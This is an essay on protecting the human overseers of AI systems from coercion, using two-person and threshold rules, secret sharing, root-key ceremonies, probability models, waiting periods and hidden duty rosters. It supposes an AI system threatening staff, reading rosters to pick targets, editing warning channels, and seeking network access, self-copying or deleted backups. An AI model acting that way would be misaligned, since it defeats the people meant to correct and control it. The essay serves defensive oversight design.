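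Moving house is the best opportunity to keep an address private, because brokers do not yet have the new one. In some American states, a lawyer can arrange for a trust to own a home so that the employee's name does not appear in the property record. This has to happen before the purchase. An employer could offer this legal advice, and help with having mail sent elsewhere, to anyone who takes on control authority.

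None of these measures will keep a secret out of a breached database or erase an old post made under a false name. Staff can close unused accounts and delete messages they would not want read, but they should assume that some of this material will survive. An employer's promise not to penalise them if it comes out reduces a blackmailer's leverage more than further deletions do.

Home security is also worth paying for, because an address that has been public for ten years will probably stay findable. Better locks, an alarm and a local police officer who knows the address reduce the harm someone who comes to the house could do, and they still work after a broker republishes the profile.

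## Dividing authority so that one coerced person is not enough

An overseer may give in to a threat even if her address is well hidden and her employer supports her. Her employer can prepare for this by making sure nobody can do serious damage alone. Dividing authority in this way weakens a threat at the fifth step, effect. For example, an engineer who does everything a blackmailer demands still cannot restore an AI system's network access if a colleague also has to approve it.

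A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. A threshold rule requires any k of n authorised people, for example any three of seven, to agree before an action takes effect.

### Two-person rules

The best-known two-person rule is the one for American nuclear missile crews. Launching a missile takes two keys, which, according to *Two-man rule* (The President and the Bomb), are too far apart for one person to turn both in quick succession. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, as Bunn noted in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

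The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to know the safety requirements of the task, spot a wrong act promptly, and step in at once to stop it. Two people who both have only interim certification may not form a team. By this standard, a second administrator would not qualify if she could not follow the commands her colleague was typing.

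The Air Force now states a more modest aim for its two-person rule. Its 2013 instruction, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act". The current instruction aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. Staff must report whenever someone had the chance to tamper with a weapon alone, even if nothing happened. An AI developer could require a similar report whenever it finds that one person could have changed a system's permissions alone.

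Banks use what they call dual control. Typically, two employees each know half of a vault's combination, so a gang that holds one employee's family hostage cannot open the vault through her alone. Companies also use dual control for payments. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) described a company that requires at least three executives to sign each cheque, so that a dishonest executive would need two accomplices.

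### Splitting a secret

Shamir begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, each possible group of five must be blocked by a separate lock that nobody in the group can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of padlocks. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis, but one person can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A parabola takes three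 points to determine, so using one would require three people. The real scheme works with remainders after division by a prime number, so that too few points leave every possible secret equally likely.

Shamir also showed how to give senior people more weight. If the company's president holds three points, each vice-president two and each executive one, a three-point rule lets the president sign alone. This is convenient, but it removes the protection against coercion, because an attacker then needs to threaten only the president. An AI developer that lets its chief executive override a threshold rule has the same weakness.

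Secret sharing protects a cryptographic key, but many decisions about an AI system, such as postponing a retraining run, do not involve one. Those decisions need software or a written procedure that requires a minimum number of approvals. Anyone who can change the software or the list of approvers can get around that rule, so changing the list should take at least as many people as the action it protects.

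### The internet's root key

The most public example of a threshold rule protects the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the system's answers, and trust in those signatures depends on a single root key. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the key holders, the key is kept in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. Staff use it only in formal ceremonies witnessed by members of the internet community.

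Under PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), activating a device takes three of seven "crypto officers", and other people have to open the room and the safes. (PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.) The whole process takes at least seven people from four roles, and nobody may hold two roles. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven people.

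Recovery is therefore at least as well protected as normal use. Ordinary companies often protect recovery less well. If a single help-desk employee can reset both approvers' passwords, a coercer only needs to threaten that employee.

PTI estimates that if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 percent. Opening the safes also takes one person from each of two pairs, which lowers the combined chance to about one in 28,000, and the two people who control the room lower it further. But PTI's estimate is a binomial probability, which assumes that one person's dishonesty doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

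### If each person decides independently

The same assumption makes a two-person rule look very strong against coercion. Suppose that 20 percent of threatened people comply, and that 80 percent of those stay silent. Let s be the chance that a threatened person does both:

s = 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

If an action needs two particular people, and each decides independently, the chance that both comply and stay silent is s², or about 0.026. With three people it is s³, or about 0.004. Each additional person therefore makes coercion about six times less likely to succeed.

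Better reporting makes dividing authority more effective. If only 20 percent of those who comply stay silent, s falls from 16 percent to 4 percent, and the chance that two people both comply and stay silent falls to 0.16 percent, or about one in 600. Adding a second person without better reporting would have lowered the original 16 percent only to 2.6 percent.

### When one threat moves everyone

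People in the same organisation rarely decide independently. Suppose instead that in 10 percent of cases the threat is strong enough to move everyone, and that otherwise each person gives in and stays silent with probability 0.067. The average for one person is still about 0.16:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.067 ≈ 0.16

For two people, however, the chance is now

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.067² ≈ 0.104

| People who must give in | Independent | Correlated |
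|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

In the correlated case, once one person has given in, the chance that the second does too is about 65 percent rather than 16. Adding a third or a fifth person barely lowers the chance that everyone gives in, because in 10 percent of cases everyone gives in regardless of how many people there are. Making those cases rarer helps much more. If they fell to 1 percent, the chance that two people both give in would fall to about 1.4 percent. PTI's estimate is also vulnerable to a shared cause. If there were one chance in a thousand that something corrupted all the key holders together, the true risk would be at least a thousand times the published one.

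A single data breach that exposes an entire oversight team's vetting files could give a threatener leverage over everyone at once. An employer can reduce this risk by keeping the approvers' files apart, or by choosing one approver from an outside organisation whose records it does not hold. The root key operator uses outsiders for much the same reason. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) requires that crypto officers and recovery key holders come from separate organisations with no affiliation to the bodies that run the root.

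Two approvers with the same manager are also less independent than they look. If the manager gives in to coercion, she can tell both of them that the request is urgent and already agreed, so the coercer doesn't need to threaten either approver. Approvers should therefore report to different managers and be free to refuse a request from anyone, including the chief executive.

Victims of extortion tend to imitate each other, so someone threatening two approvers may tell the second that the first has already agreed. Approvers should have a private way to check with each other, such as calling a number they already know.

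Physical distance between approvers matters when the threatener can use force. A two-person rule often puts both people in the same room so that each can watch the other, but an armed gang that enters the room controls both. Approvers in different cities are harder to threaten with violence, though they are less able to see when a colleague is frightened. An AI system that can only send messages gains nothing from their being in the same room, so for that threat an employer can decide where they work on other grounds.

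### Signing without looking

If the second approver accepts whatever a colleague sends, a threatener needs to coerce only the colleague. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses made more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these "primed" checks produced no significant fall in medication errors.

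*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, helps explain why. Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some saw no point in rechecking a familiar medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

This evidence does not prove that independent checks work. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent. The nurses were also looking for honest mistakes. A coerced engineer would try to make her request look routine, so a careless colleague would probably miss it more often than an honest mistake.

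Suppose that the second approver signs without looking half the time, and otherwise stops the action unless she too gives in to a threat. The chance of success is then

0.16 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16) ≈ 0.09

If the second approver signs without checking the request herself, requiring two approvals is almost as weak a protection as when both approvers are likely to fail together, even though the threat is no stronger. To avoid this, she should read the original request, not a summary written by the AI system, and reach her own view before she sees her colleague's. The employer should require two approvals only for the few actions that could do serious harm, because someone who signs forty requests a day will soon stop reading them.

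### Make stopping easy and loosening hard

Requiring several people for every decision would be a mistake, because someone could then block a shutdown by coercing just one of them. If one person could order a shutdown alone, the chance of that person giving in would be 16 percent. If two particular people had to agree, the chance that at least one gave in would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29 percent.

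Any one person should be able to order a stop, but loosening a restriction, such as restoring network access or approving a release, should need several people. If any one of five people can order a stop, a threatener has to silence all five to prevent it. If the five decide independently, the chance of silencing them all is 0.16⁵, or about one in 9,500. The Air Force rule is similar, since it requires two people to work on a weapon but requires either of them to stop a wrong act immediately.

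A threshold rule does not by itself give one person this power to stop a change. Shamir points out that the choice of how many people must agree, out of how many in total, lets a large enough majority act while a large enough minority can block it. If any three of five people can loosen a restriction, blocking the change takes three refusals, so one alarmed overseer cannot block it alone. She needs a separate power to halt the change while others review it.

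The figure of one in 9,500 also assumes that all five people know a stop is needed. If only the engineer on the night shift has seen a warning, the threatener needs to silence only her. Warnings should therefore reach all five at the same time, through a channel that the AI system cannot edit. The figure assumes, too, that people respond to threats independently. If one threat in ten would make everyone give in, the chance of preventing a stop rises to about 10 percent, however many people have the power to order one.

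The main drawback of making the system easy to stop is false alarms. If each of five people wrongly stops it once in ten years, there will be a false stop every two years on average. A competitor, or an extortionist who wants to show what he can do, might also use threats to cause a stop. If whoever makes the threats targets all five people, and one person's report would not prevent another from stopping the system, the chance that at least one gives in and stays silent is about 58 percent.

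Whether one person should be able to stop a system alone depends on what stopping it does. Pausing a research model for an afternoon does little harm, and the employer can protect staff from blame for pausing it in good faith. Stopping a system that a hospital relies on could hurt patients, so one person could instead be allowed to switch it to a limited mode that keeps essential services running. Restarting the full system loosens a restriction, so it should require several people even if the stop was a mistake.

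### Missing key holders

A rule that requires everyone to take part fails if one person cannot. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, held an election whose result could be read only if all three trustees supplied their keys. One trustee lost a key, and the association announced that it could not recover the result (notice reposted in Gutmann 2025, *When your security is too secure*). According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the rerun would need any two of the three keys.

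That change made failure much less likely but would make coercion easier. The table compares several rules, assuming that each person is unavailable 5 percent of the time, that s is 0.16, and that the threatener contacts every key holder and they decide independently. In the third column, a report cancels only the reporting person's approval. In the fourth, half of those who refuse also report the threat, and one report from anybody freezes the whole request.

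| Approvals needed | Too few people available | Threat succeeds, reports cancel one approval | Threat succeeds, any report freezes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 of 2 | 10% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

If a report of coercion cancels only one approval, letting any two of five people approve an action is slightly worse than relying on one person, because the threatener can try all five and needs only two to give in. Spare approvers help when someone is ill or loses a key, and freezing the request after any report removes most of the disadvantage of having them.

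On these numbers, three of five is a reasonable compromise for a small team. Five of seven protects better against coercion, but few organisations have seven people who understand a system well enough to judge a request, and filling the remaining places with people who don't would bring back the problem of people signing requests without checking them.

### More people, more targets

Each additional approver is another person someone may threaten, and whose family may also need protection. The new approver may also be dishonest. If 5 percent of people are dishonest, the chance that a group includes at least one dishonest person rises from 5 percent with one member to about 23 percent with five.

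The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure. A larger force is more likely to include an insider, and each guard may try less hard because others are there. Bunn replied that a larger force also makes a two-person rule possible, which limits what one insider can do. In one of Sagan's models, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and protection collapses to zero at six guards. When Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, protection rose much higher and never collapsed.

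Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's hypotheses in *How a System Backfires* and found that adding guards can backfire if one failure can bring down the whole system. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Bunn noted that no public data existed on how strong any of these effects are. For AI oversight, it seems safest to add approvers only where one person's failure cannot defeat the others' checks.

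### Waiting periods and actions that can be undone

A waiting period before an approved action takes effect gives coerced people time to report the threat and colleagues time to object. It works better when several people have to approve. In an earlier example, a coerced engineer had a one in ten chance each day of telling someone, and a 48 percent chance of still being silent after a week. With two coerced engineers who decide independently, the chance that both were still silent would be 23 percent after a week and 0.2 percent after 30 days.

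A delay before changes take effect is a particular problem for hostage-takers, who would have to hold their captives until it ends. It hinders a blackmailer less, because he can wait too. The delay also achieves nothing unless somebody looks at the change during it, so the employer should send each pending change to people who did not approve it and let any one of them put it on hold for review.

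The usual objection to dividing authority is that some changes cannot wait. The Air Force permits exceptions to its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and requires staff to report them. But a coerced employee can also declare an emergency, so this exception may become the easiest way around the rule. An AI developer can avoid much of this danger by allowing emergency changes to tighten restrictions but never loosen them.

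Another way to reduce the pressure is to keep a reserve. IANA notes that if key holders arrived at a ceremony and found the root key permanently lost, they would still have signatures for at least 33 days of operation. Nobody would have to skip safeguards that day to keep the internet running. Likewise, a hospital that could manage for two weeks without its AI system would not have to rush to restore it.

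Access that expires also limits what one coerced act can achieve. A signature made with the root key is valid for at most 21 days. An AI system's extra permissions could similarly end after a day unless somebody renewed them. The number of approvals could depend on how hard the action is to undo. One person might approve a few hours of access to a test database. Copying the system to a computer outside the company, deleting its backups or giving it the power to change its own permissions could be impossible to reverse, so these actions should require approval from several people and a waiting period.

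### Rotation and private duty rosters

Rotation limits how long any one person is worth threatening. Shamir's scheme makes rotation easy because an organisation can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new line or curve. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so someone who obtained one share by threats last year and another this year could not use them together. The organisation must still withdraw enough old shares that those left cannot recover the secret.

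Planned rotation may not happen in practice. According to IANA's 2020 statement, officers and recovery key holders serve limited terms, but four of the 21 current holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* have served since 2010. Their experience is valuable, but anyone who wants to threaten them has had plenty of time to learn about them.

Choosing approvers at random for each request makes it harder for a threatener to know whom to threaten. It also prevents a coerced engineer from picking the colleague least likely to read her request. If software draws two people from a group of five, there are ten possible pairs, so someone who threatens two people without knowing the result has a one in ten chance of finding the right pair. That lowers the chance of success from 2.6 percent to about 0.26 percent. Threatening all five would raise it to only about 0.45 percent, if half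 of those who refused reported the threat and any report froze the request. If an approver is absent, the software should draw the replacement too.

This advantage disappears if the AI system can read the duty roster. Shared calendars, travel bookings and automatic out-of-office replies could also reveal who is on duty. The employer should keep the roster where the system cannot access it and tell approvers about a request only when they need to act. Colleagues will still notice patterns over time, so the rule must remain secure even if the roster leaks.

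The root key operator takes the opposite approach and publishes the names of every key holder and 12 backups to win public confidence. It can take that risk because a key holder can do nothing alone and the devices sit in guarded buildings. AI developers also need public trust, but they can earn some of it by publishing the rule without the names. Similarly, the Air Force marks two-person areas on its bases at their internal entrances but forbids signs outside.

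Publishing the rule also serves the same purpose as the signs on Schelling's trucks, which told robbers the driver could not open the locks. A developer can say openly, including in documents its AI systems read, that no single person can loosen a restriction and that any one of several people can stop the system.
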